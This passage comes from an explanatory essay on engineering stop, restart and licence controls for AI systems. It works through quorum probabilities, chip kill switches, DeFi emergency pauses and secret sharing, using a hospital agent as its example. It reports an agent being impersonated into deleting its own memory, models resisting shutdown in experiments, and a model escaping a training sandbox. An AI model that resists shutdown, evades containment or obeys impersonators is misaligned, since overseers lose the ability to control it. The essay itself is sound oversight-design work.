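Finally, these checks have to run outside the AI. The stranger who took over an agent by borrowing its owner's display name was a researcher in the study by Shapira and colleagues. The agent, Ash, used Discord, a chat platform where people can change their display name but not their account number. In a channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, Ash compared the account numbers and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. There Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages and obeyed, even deleting the files that held its own memory and instructions.

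Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and in another test an agent rejected more than fourteen variations of a fake administrator command. The case shows that such an attack can work but doesn't establish how often. But an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent account number to the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on every other channel. A gate would apply the same check to every order, regardless of what is in the agent's memory.

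Keeping the gate outside the AI also helps when the AI resists shutdown, because the gate can revoke its credentials without its cooperation. In the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the model's standing instructions, which rank above anything a user types, made most models more likely to resist.

These checks make wrongful stops harder to cause, but each can also block a genuine order, for example if the office's key has expired or its clock is wrong. When an order fails a check, the gate should alert the night manager, who can call the office on a number the hospital already has. Regular drills would expose most expired keys before an emergency.

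### Run until stopped, or stop unless renewed

Most stop functions leave a system running until someone intervenes. Licence renewal reverses this default by stopping the system unless new permission to run arrives on schedule. Railways have long used a similar principle. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required a driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

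Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building licence renewal into the chips that run AI models. His main reason is that nobody can reliably send a stop command to a stolen chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. With built-in renewal, the chip would stop by itself when its licence ran out.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. To renew permission, a block generates a nonce, a single-use random number, and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit, then adds to its usage allowance. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing some essential task, such as addition or directing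 data across the chip. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a power cut erases any remaining permission.

The large number of blocks is meant to reverse attackers' usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness. They would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

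Petrie's main concern is a secret project, with a budget of about $1 billion, to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He also considers governments that have chips and may know of undisclosed weaknesses. The table below summarizes his list of attacks and countermeasures.

| Attack | How it works | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a licence | One valid licence grants unlimited use | A new nonce for every licence |
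| Avoiding the blocks | Software uses only parts of the chip that no block controls | An audit to ensure that several blocks control every path |
| Causing errors | A laser or voltage change makes a block skip its check | Thousands of separate blocks, random timing and error detectors |
| Editing the circuits | An ion beam rewires a block | Security circuits right beside the circuits they control |
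| Extracting secrets | Probing reveals a private key | No private key on the chip |
| Corrupting the supply chain | Someone adds a hidden flaw during design or manufacture | Audits of the design and physical inspection of sample chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | An attacker forges licences | Several algorithms, and some blocks that use no cryptography |
| Stealing the authoriser's key | The thief issues unlimited licences | Secure hardware, several parties who must cooperate, and different keys for different batches |
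| Deleting the authoriser's key | Nobody can issue licences, so the chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places |
| Cutting the network | Requests and licences cannot get through | Licences that last for days, satellite links or physical delivery |

Having thousands of blocks helps against someone who tampers with chips one at a time, but not against someone who steals the authoriser's key, because every block in the batch will accept the thief's licences. Petrie builds the public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can alter it, which also prevents anyone from replacing it after a theft. Using different keys for different batches limits the damage, and so would dividing each key among several parties.

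The design is still a proposal, and it would protect only chips that manufacturers have yet to make. It is also slow. If a busy chip uses up each licence evenly over a day and trouble begins at a random moment, the chip will run for another 12 hours on average, and for up to 24. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but make a network failure more likely to halt harmless systems. The hospital's agent could cause a lot of confusion in 12 hours, so licence renewal works better as a backup to a stop command than as a replacement for one.

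An expired licence doesn't produce a safe state either, because a chip that stops halfway through a calculation won't save the queue or print the list. Software would have to monitor the remaining allowance and start an orderly handover before the allowance ran out.

### Stolen and lost keys

Changing the default also changes what happens when a key falls into the wrong hands or disappears.

| | An attacker steals the key | The holders lose the key |
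|---|---|---|
| **Stop commands** | The attacker can cause wrongful stops | Nobody can use the key to stop the system |
| **Licence renewal** | The attacker can keep the system running, which defeats the stop | Everything halts when the current licences run out |

With stop commands, an extortionist wants to steal the key, while someone trying to keep a dangerous system running wants to destroy the key or block the channel. Licence renewal reverses these aims. An extortionist can then cause a mass halt without stealing anything, by deleting the key, cutting the network or forcing the authoriser to withhold licences.

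A designer should therefore decide which failure would be worse before choosing a default. If an unauthorised AI project is running on smuggled chips, a halt harms few people who deserve protection, so requiring licence renewal makes sense. If hospitals depend on the chips, losing the key could disrupt care in many places at once. The authoriser would then need long licences and backup keys, which both weaken the stop. A backup, for example, gives thieves another key to steal.

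The hospital can use a milder form of licence renewal without special chips. The agent's permission to confirm bookings could expire every eight hours unless the manager of the incoming shift renews it. If she forgets, the agent can still propose bookings, so staff have more work but lose no information. Someone who steals her login could keep renewing the permission, but the night manager could still revoke it with a stop command. The manager may also start renewing the permission out of habit, so she should see the agent's recent errors before she renews it.

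### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, strongly opposes hardware kill switches. In an August 2025 post on the company's blog, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would create permanent flaws beyond the owner's control, which hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the American government a way to read users' communications. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and the project failed. Reber distinguished kill switches from features that let owners choose to erase a lost phone remotely. He also warned that hardware controls would damage trust in American technology.

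Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, though that doesn't make its security argument wrong. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China.

Proponents had already answered parts of this objection. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences for AI chips. They argued that the licences would not require secret monitoring or an insecure back door. Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist, although the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks. One of Petrie's design goals is to prevent anyone from misusing the security blocks to stop legitimate work, steal data or alter calculations. His main design stores no secret on the chip, so taking one chip apart would not reveal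 how to unlock the others.

These replies deal better with hidden flaws in the chip than with control of the key. Thousands of blocks can still all depend on one authoriser. Requiring several parties to approve each licence would make theft harder, but an owner would still need permission from someone else to use a chip it had bought. After seeing the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lose his Microsoft email account, a European hospital might reasonably refuse this arrangement if all of those parties were in the United States. Better engineering can't settle that objection, because it depends on who holds the keys and what rules those holders must follow.

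### A default with a time limit

A system can also keep running while people investigate an alarm, then pause if they haven't cleared it by a deadline. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from 2026 works this way.

The alarms come from detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or small piece of text, it processes. According to OpenAI, these detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system finds something suspicious. Responders then have up to 30 more minutes to act, so dangerous activity could continue for about an hour after it is first detected, even if both time limits are met.

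The advantage is that responders no longer need proof of danger before they stop. People often fail to use a stop even when the rules require it. Perez cites research finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon all of them. Under OpenAI's rule, a team that is still unsure at the deadline is expected to pause.

The rule causes some wrongful stops by accident and also lets attackers cause them without stealing a credential. Anyone who can trigger convincing alarms faster than the team can disprove them can keep work paused. Removing the deadline would stop that attack but let a real danger continue while the team argued.

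The rule also depends on people carrying it out. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 2 September 2026, OpenAI told two members of the House of Representatives that its engineers were building automated shutdown. Eighteen days later, a model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took staff roughly two and a half more hours to halt the run by hand.

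OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after the incident. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the second such pause, made because the security upgrades that followed the attack on Hugging Face had proved insufficient.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if Control Room itself fails. This prevents an attacker or a rogue agent from keeping a model running by disabling the stop function, but crashing Control Room would halt research across the company. OpenAI can probably tolerate that, but a hospital that applied the same default to its scheduling agent would need enough staff on duty to assign beds by hand whenever the stop function crashed.

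The hospital could use a shorter deadline and a milder default. When a serious alarm sounds, the gate would immediately prevent the agent from confirming bookings and give the night manager ten minutes to lift that limit or order a full halt. If she did neither, the limit would stay in place and the gate would alert her deputy. The gate should keep time itself, because a manager dealing with a medical emergency may not notice that ten minutes have passed.

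## Deciding how many holders must agree to stop and to restart

The gate can check that an order to the hospital's agent is genuine, but it also needs a rule for how many holders must give that order before it takes effect. A quorum, or k-of-n rule, requires at least k of n holders to agree. Under a 1-of-5 rule, any one of the five holders can stop the agent, while a 3-of-5 rule requires three of them to agree.

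### One switch or many

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) want to spread authority over AI widely because they fear that a small group could use AI to seize power. A dictator needs soldiers and officials willing to obey, but someone who commanded enough military AI might not need them. They recommend contracts that let companies and governments each veto dangerous deployments, and command structures in which no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Under these proposals, one party is enough to stop a deployment, but several people must agree before military AI acts.

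Others value giving many people a stop switch because it gives them leverage over the developer. If a developer's board members, its regulator and several politicians could each halt its model, the developer would have a strong reason to fix a safety problem before one of them did. But a politician could also use that leverage to pursue a grudge.

Opponents argue that any kill switch would be a target for attackers. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls a mandated kill switch a backdoor that would build a point of failure into banks, power grids and water systems. It concedes that a kill switch threatens only the availability of a service, whereas the Clipper chip exposed private messages. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists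 argue that Congress should focus on testing, security and resilience instead.

Both articles oppose requiring any switch. Since developers can already turn off the models they run, the argument is stronger against giving more people or agencies the power to order a stop. Its weight depends on how much each additional holder raises the risk of a wrongful stop and lowers the risk of a failed one.

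### Calculating the risks

Suppose the hospital, the developer, the cloud company, the regulator and the city's emergency office each have one vote on stopping the agent. An attacker has a 2% chance of capturing each vote in a given year. In an emergency, each holder has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to act. These figures are invented, and for now we assume that one holder's capture or failure to act doesn't change the odds for the others.

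The chance that the attacker captures the hospital and the developer but nobody else is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98. Five holders make ten possible pairs, so the chance of capturing exactly two is ten times that figure. An attacker who needs two votes can also use three, four or five, so those chances have to be added. For n holders, each with a chance p of capture, the general formula is:

P(wrongful stop) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

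Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n.

A stop fails when fewer than k holders can act, which means that at least n − k + 1 are out of action. If three of five must agree, losing three leaves only two, one short of the quorum. When each holder has a chance q of being out of action, the formula is:

P(failed stop) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − k + 1 to j = n

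| Votes needed to stop | Wrongful stop, per year | Failed stop, per emergency | Holders an attacker must disable to block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.046% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.86% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 8.1% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 41% | 1 |

The best quorum depends on how often emergencies happen and how much harm failed and wrongful stops do. With one emergency a year, requiring two votes is best across a wide range of harm ratios. Letting a single holder stop the agent is better only if a failed stop does more than about 200 times as much harm as a wrongful one, and requiring three votes is better only if a wrongful stop does at least twice as much harm as a failed one. If emergencies come once a decade, larger quorums look better, and three votes are better than two unless a failed stop does nearly five times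 as much harm as a wrongful one.

Opponents of extra switches are right about rules that let any one holder stop the system. With twenty holders, such a rule raises the yearly risk of a wrongful stop to 33%. The fifteen additional holders add almost no protection, because the chance that all five original holders would fail was already one in 100,000. A designer can instead require three of the twenty to agree, which lowers the risk of a wrongful stop to 0.7%, and a stop would still almost never fail for lack of available holders. The difficulty is finding twenty holders who are really independent.

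If k of n holders must agree to stop the system, an attacker has to capture k of them to force a stop or disable n − k + 1 to block one. Those numbers add up to n + 1, so if the number of holders stays at five, requiring one more vote makes a stop harder to force but easier to block. Disabling a holder may be much easier than capturing one. A flood of phone calls like the one during Ukraine's 2015 blackout could keep a holder from hearing that their vote is needed.

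The same arithmetic applies to keeping the system running under licence renewal. If three of five holders must sign every renewal, an extortionist can halt the system by preventing any three of them from signing.

### How industrial controllers vote

Engineers who design safety instrumented systems make the same choice for sensors and valves. A pressure sensor can miss a dangerous surge (a "failure on demand") or report a surge that never happened and cause an unnecessary shutdown (a "spurious trip"). *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline with two shutdown valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so the second protects against the first being stuck open but doubles the chance that one will close by mistake.

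The pipeline has a one-out-of-two arrangement. In a two-out-of-two arrangement both devices must agree, and in a two-out-of-three arrangement any two must agree. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the general rule that a k-out-of-n system can tolerate n − k failures to act and k − 1 false alarms.

The table below applies Ye's formulas to a hypothetical sensor. The sensor raises a false alarm once in ten years, and engineers take three days to repair it. About once in fifty years, it develops a hidden fault that would stop it from acting, which engineers find at a yearly test. The figures leave out failures with a shared cause.

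| Arrangement | Unnecessary shutdowns | Failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | One in 10 years | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | One in 5 years | 0.013% |
| Two-out-of-two | One in 6,000 years | 2% |
| Two-out-of-three | One in 2,000 years | 0.04% |

Two-out-of-three does well on both measures because it tolerates one sensor failing in either direction, but it is weaker after that failure. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that if one unit is stuck signalling a shutdown, a signal from either of the others will trigger one. If a unit is stuck signalling that all is well, a shutdown requires signals from both of the others. The same would be true of three override holders. Once an attacker has captured one, a single further vote stops the agent, and while one is unreachable on an aeroplane, the other two must both vote to stop it.

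Repair time matters in Ye's formulas because a second false alarm causes a shutdown only if engineers haven't yet fixed the first sensor. Similarly, a stolen credential is useful to an attacker only until its holder replaces it. In the five-holder example, an attacker could steal one vote in January and another in November, then use both. If every holder replaced their credentials monthly, the attacker would have to steal two in the same month, and the yearly risk under a 2-of-5 rule would fall from 0.38% to about 0.03% without adding any holders.

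### When one event captures everyone

All these figures change if one event can capture several holders. If the five-holder example also includes a 1% yearly chance of a common-cause failure that captures all five, such as a flaw in a login app they share, the risk of a wrongful stop under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.008% to about 1%. Requiring all five to agree would not help, because the attacker would have all five votes, so keeping the holders independent matters more than raising the quorum.

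Failed stops can also have a common cause. If a network outage has a 1% chance of cutting off every holder during an emergency, the 1-of-5 rule's chance of failure rises from 0.001% to about 1%.

A common-cause failure requires both a shared cause and something that carries it to all the components. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) call the second a coupling mechanism in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. In the login example, the flaw is the cause and the holders' use of the same app is the mechanism. The hospital can't prevent every software flaw, but it can ask two of the holders to use a different app.

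Engineers often describe the problem with the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommended beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. The industry's data handbook had used 5% to 7%, so engineers had probably been too optimistic about their backups. Results varied widely between installations, and for some kinds of equipment, certain sites had no common-cause failures while others had a great many.

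If a single cause affecting all five holders accounted for 15% of captures in the five-holder example, it would add a 0.3% yearly risk of a wrongful stop, about forty times the original figure for three votes. Nobody has measured a beta factor for override holders. It may well be higher than for valves, because attackers, unlike corrosion, look for shared weaknesses. In April 2026, thieves took $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading service, after what the security firm Runtime Verification describes as a single weeks-long campaign to deceive the people who held its keys.

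AI could become a common cause of failure. Davidson and colleagues point out that buying military AI from several organisations gives little protection if those organisations all used one company's AI to build it. Override holders could make a similar mistake by using the same model to check whether an alarm is real. An attacker who fooled that model could mislead all five holders at once without stealing anything.

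### Fewer votes to stop than to restart

So far the hospital has been looking for one quorum, but it doesn't have to use the same number for every action. A brief, limited stop does little harm if it's a mistake, so one holder should be able to order it. A long halt does more harm, and a wrongful restart can put a dangerous agent back in operation. An attacker has the most to gain from redirecting the agent.

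For the hospital, a reasonable rule would be:

- Any one holder can stop the agent from confirming bookings for an hour. It can still propose them.
- Two holders can extend that limit or shut the agent down completely.
- Three holders must agree to restart the agent after a shutdown, or to redirect it.

Each year, there is a 9.6% chance that an attacker could impose the one-hour limit. That hour would give staff some extra work, and the time under the limit would average about six minutes a year. An attacker could capture enough votes to force a full shutdown in 0.38% of years and a restart in 0.008%, as long as the holders are independent.

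There should be a default for when the hour passes and nobody else has responded. If the only evidence is one holder's request, the limit should lapse, because otherwise one person could impose it indefinitely. If a serious alarm is still open, the limit should stay in place until someone deals with the alarm. A full shutdown should never lapse by itself, since that would restart the agent without the three required votes.

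This rule works only if the power to stop the agent is separate from the power to change it. If one password does both, a single vote is enough to redirect the agent, whatever the written rule requires. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), which examines online organisations that decide by member vote, warns against treating a narrow pause role like an unrestricted key for upgrading software. It recommends judging emergency powers by what they can affect, what activates them, how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them.

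### Emergency pauses in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance offers the best evidence on such rules. Its lending and trading services run as programs on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. Many of these programs include an emergency pause, and the people who hold the keys to it often share a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of them sign. The ledger records when they sign.

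Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency mechanism could have applied in 601 of them, and somebody used one in 130. In a closer study of 52 cases, a fixed group of keyholders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes, while a delegated committee took 60 to 90 minutes and a vote of the whole membership took days or weeks. The binomial formulas don't include this delay, so a stop that gets its three votes after an hour counts as a success even though an agent could have reassigned every bed by then.

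Speed did not guarantee success, as containment averaged 38% for fixed groups, 54% for committees and 88% for full votes. But the study included only nine committee cases and five full votes, and the votes were mostly about recovering money that someone else had already frozen. The "fixed group" category also mixes keys that work alone with keys that need several signatures, so the study can't show how adding a signature affects speed.

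Elem and Talmon estimate the cost of an emergency power by multiplying how long it takes to work by the damage done per minute, then adding the disruption the power itself causes. They also add a standing cost for having the power at all, because its existence makes users trust the system less. They admit that designers can't estimate this standing cost with much confidence. This uncertainty is a serious limitation for anyone choosing a quorum, because the standing cost includes the risk that an attacker captures the power.

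The study gives some support for starting with a limited stop. Interventions aimed at particular accounts or features contained problems about as well as broad ones and were slightly faster. But they can miss part of the problem. In November 2025 a blockchain company froze a thief's accounts within two hours, but the thief still got away with 78.5% of the money because he or she had found a way to authorise transfers from an account nobody had frozen.

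#### The Kelp theft

On 18 April 2026 attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues the cryptocurrency token rsETH. Kelp used a bridge, a program that holds tokens on one blockchain and releases them when it receives a valid message from another. Galaxy Research (2026) explains that Kelp's bridge needed approval from only one verifier, a service run by LayerZero. The verifier consulted several servers to check what had happened on the other blockchain. The attackers corrupted two of those servers and overwhelmed the rest with traffic, so the verifier relied on the corrupted ones and approved a forged message.

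The theft took place at 17:35 in a single transaction, too quickly for any group of people to vote on stopping it. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that Kelp's emergency multisig paused its main programs 46 minutes later, at 18:21. The pause blocked two more attempts, at 18:26 and 18:28, that would have taken another $100 million or so.

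Kelp had its quorums the wrong way round. A single verifier could release money, which was hard to recover, while a pause, which Kelp could reverse, needed a multisig. Kelp and LayerZero blamed each other. Kelp DAO (2026) stressed that an outside provider ran the compromised equipment, while LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp's choice of a single verifier. Both explanations fit the facts. LayerZero has since said it will no longer approve messages for any service that relies on one verifier.

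The thief used the stolen tokens as security for loans from other services, including Aave. Aave's emergency group, which needs five of its nine members to agree, froze the affected markets 77 minutes after the theft. It later froze a much larger market as a precaution, then partly reversed that freeze because it was blocking new deposits that the market badly needed. Aave took half an hour longer than Kelp, but it was a different organisation facing an indirect threat, so the delay is weak evidence of how quorum size affects speed.

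Within days, nine of the twelve members of another emergency council, at the blockchain Arbitrum, moved about $71 million of the proceeds to a wallet that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can unlock. To do this, they briefly rewrote the bridge's software to send a message in the thief's name. Few people will object to the result, but Galaxy Research notes that the council could use the same power for any purpose and without delay. In the hospital's terms, this is a power to redirect, and nine votes out of twelve is a sensible minimum for it.

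#### A rule already in use

Lido, which pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards, uses software called *CircuitBreaker* that lets a committee pause its assigned program, but not restart the program or move any money. The committee can pause the program only once, for a fixed period that is currently 21 days, and needs a vote of the whole membership to regain that power. A committee that fails to send a test signal within a year automatically loses its authority, so forgotten keys don't stay valid.

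The proposal for *CircuitBreaker* explains the 21 days. A vote takes five days and may need repeating, a compulsory delay adds at least four more, and the last seven are for investigating. A hospital needs a far shorter period, but it could calculate one the same way, from the time its other holders need to wake up, check the evidence and vote.

An earlier version needed three of six signatures for a pause. According to Lido, the programs then restarted automatically unless the membership voted to extend the pause. Attackers who captured the committee could at most pause withdrawals for 14 days. Nobody used that version in three years, which suggests the committee didn't abuse its power but doesn't show that the pause would have worked in a crisis.

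When one Lido supporter asked how long a decentralised service could justify keeping a centralised stop, another replied that it could do so "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond." The same reasoning applies to the hospital's agent, which can certainly fail before five organisations can hold a meeting.

At Lido, a committee has to approve deposits, but any one member can halt them, so a single honest member can prevent a theft even if most of the others are involved. Elem and Talmon report that the core team at Liqwid, a lending service, can halt part of the service with one signature when price data fails, while a separate pause group needs four signatures.

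### Repeated nuisance stops

A captured holder could defeat the hospital's one-hour limit by renewing the stop every hour. The average time lost would then be far more than six minutes a year. Repeated false alarms also wear down the people who respond to them. Ye warns that operators who stop trusting a safety function may bypass it. Night-shift staff who have lost four hours to false alarms, for example, might well find a way around the gate. Ye also warns that every unnecessary restart is another opportunity for human error.

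Lido's single-use rule deals with most of this. After one holder has imposed the limit, the gate could reject further solo stops from that holder until two others restore the right, so an attacker with one stolen vote could impose the limit for only one hour. The holder could still vote with someone else for a full shutdown.

But an attacker could exploit the single-use rule by staging harmless incidents so that honest holders use up their stops before the real attack. The hospital should therefore restore a holder's right to stop the system soon after an honest mistake, ideally within the same shift. It should also not let the power to stop it expire on a fixed date. In November 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its team paused the newer pools of money, but the pause function in some older pools had expired, and the attackers stole from those.

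### Systems that are dangerous to halt

Letting one holder stop a system makes sense only if a short stop is fairly safe. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety instrumented systems, classifies unnecessary activations of these systems as "safe failures". Lundteigen and Rausand point out that such activations can be hazardous, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving.

Suppose the hospital used a second AI system to adjust its ventilators. No single holder should be able to switch the ventilators off, but one holder could be allowed to freeze the current settings while nurses take over. If engineers cannot find a limited fallback state that is safe for at least a few minutes, the hospital shouldn't use the system until they do. Raising the quorum would not solve the problem, because requiring three votes would make a wrongful halt less likely but delay a necessary one,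 and either would endanger patients.

Stops that are hard to undo also need more votes. MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency lending service, once had an emergency shutdown that would close the whole service and return customers' money. Elem and Talmon cite two reasons it was later abandoned: the risk of someone triggering it maliciously and the enormous effort of unwinding everything. For the hospital, deleting the agent or its records would be hard to undo, so it should need at least as many votes as a restart.

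### Holders who refuse to restart

If a restart needs three votes, any three of the five holders can block it by refusing. They may have good reasons, but they may also refuse because whoever approves a restart will be blamed if a patient is harmed, while few people will blame a holder who waits. If each holder independently had a 30% chance of refusing out of caution, a restart would fail about 16% of the time. In practice, one refusal makes the next easier, so the true figure would probably be higher.

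The hospital can make refusals less arbitrary by agreeing on the conditions for a restart in advance. After the theft, Kelp tied its reopening to replacing the missing tokens. The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations* reports that Kelp planned to reopen withdrawals the month after the attack, about a day after the first instalment of tokens arrived, with the rest of the tokens to follow over two weeks. Anyone could check whether the tokens were there. The hospital's conditions might be that engineers have found the fault, that the agent has passed a test on last week's bookings and that every holder has replaced any stolen credentials. A holder who votes against a restart should have to name the unmet condition.

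If a dispute remains after 48 hours, the hospital could let two holders restart the agent in its proposal-only mode. Full operation would still need three votes. This would slightly help an attacker who has captured two holders, since the agent would be running again and reading patient records. The hospital could reduce that risk by giving the agent only the records of patients who are waiting for a bed.

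Automatic restart, as in Lido's design, would prevent a deadlock altogether. It suits a service where the main concern is that a small committee will freeze customers' money and refuse to release it. But it's unsuitable for an agent that holders stopped because it was dangerous, since an attacker could get the agent restarted just by keeping the holders arguing until the time limit passed.

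## Splitting and protecting the keys

If three of five holders must agree to restart the hospital's agent, the gate needs proof that three of them did. The hospital therefore needs keys that work only when enough holders cooperate. A single restart key in the night manager's safe cannot prove agreement, because anyone who copies it can act alone. Giving every holder a copy would be worse, since a thief could then steal it from any of five places.

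### How to split a secret

Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes a way to divide a secret number into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the restart key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A real key would have more than seventy digits. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing each result by 11 and keeping the remainder, so 13 becomes 2. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope between 0 and 10, in this case 3, which gives the line

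f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The shares are its heights at the next three points:

- The hospital gets f(1) = 10.
- The developer gets f(2) = 13, which becomes 2.
- The regulator gets f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

To recover the secret, the hospital and the developer work out the slope of the line. Between their points the line changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The hospital and the regulator get the same answer, because their points are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 6 / 2 = 3.

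On its own, the hospital knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so every secret remains equally likely however much computing power the hospital has.

With ordinary whole numbers, a share would leak information about the secret. The developer's share would be 13, which is the secret plus twice the slope, so the developer would know the secret is odd. Working modulo 11 removes that clue. The modulus has to be prime because recovering the secret involves division, as *Shamir Secret Sharing* explains, and division by anything except zero always works modulo a prime.

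For a 3-of-5 rule, the line becomes a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to fix.

### The danger of putting the key back together

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key. A device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device stores no secret between cheques, so nobody has to protect it against inspection.

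However, the device holds the whole key while it signs. If someone has altered its software to keep a copy, they can then sign any number of cheques without the executives. The computer that created and divided the key poses the same risk. If three holders type their shares into an infected laptop to approve one restart, the attacker can copy the key and approve every later restart without them.

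A careless or dishonest holder can also spoil the result. If the developer enters 3 instead of 2, the calculation gives 6, and no one can tell from the two numbers who entered the wrong one.

Shamir's scheme still suits a secret that people need rarely and can replace after use, such as the key to an encrypted backup. For stop and restart orders, the hospital should choose a method that never assembles the whole key in one place.

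### Counting signatures or making one jointly

The simplest method is to give each of the five holders their own ordinary private key. The gate stores the five matching public keys and restarts the agent when it has valid signatures from three holders on the same order.

The alternative is a threshold signature, a digital signature that a quorum produces jointly without the whole private key ever existing in one place (NIST, 2025).

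In the small example, the hospital and the developer can recover 7 by doubling the hospital's share and subtracting the developer's, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The hospital can therefore work with 2 × 10, which is 9 modulo 11, and the developer with −2, which is also 9, so neither needs to show the other its share.

In one common family of signatures, the signer multiplies the key by a number derived from the order, then adds a one-time random number that hides the key. Say the order's number is 4, and the hospital and developer choose random numbers 5 and 3. Working modulo 11, the hospital sends 4 × 9 + 5 = 41, which becomes 8, and the developer sends 4 × 9 + 3 = 39, which becomes 6. These add up to 14, which becomes 3. Someone with the whole key, 7, and the combined random number, 8, would get the same result, since 4 × 7 + 8 = 36 also becomes 3. The gate can check the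 signature with one public key, and nobody has assembled the whole key. Real schemes add steps to stop participants from cheating.

| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The gate can record exactly who signed | The signature usually doesn't show who took part, so the holders need a separate log |
| Speed | Holders sign in any order, whenever they are free | Many schemes need several rounds of messages among holders who are online together |
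| Replacing a holder | Someone must update the list of public keys at every gate | The remaining holders issue new shares, and the public key stays the same |
| Typical failures | An attacker adds a false holder to the gate's list | A flaw in complicated software leaks the key, or a holder drops out and the others must start again |

Separate signatures suit the hospital better. It has only five holders and one gate, so updating the list is easy, and investigators will want to know who approved a bad restart. Threshold signatures make more sense when the receiver can recognise only one fixed key, as with Petrie's chips. They can also protect holders from retaliation, because an outsider who sees the signature can't tell who voted.

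Threshold signatures are also less mature. NIST's current work on them collects reference material and does not yet set a standard (Brandão and Peralta, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, 2026). In January, 23 teams sent in 26 preliminary descriptions for the first round (*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, 2026). NIST (2026) scheduled 24 more talks for a third round in September and October, with full submissions to follow.

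One of the January proposals, listed as Mithril in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, is a threshold version of ML-DSA. ML-DSA is NIST's main standard for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The hospital could collect separate ML-DSA signatures today, but it would have to rely on a new design to combine them into one.

### Creating and storing the keys

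The best public example of protecting such a key is the domain name system, which turns names like example.org into numerical addresses. Computers use digital signatures to check that those addresses are genuine, and these signatures trace back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, guards that key.

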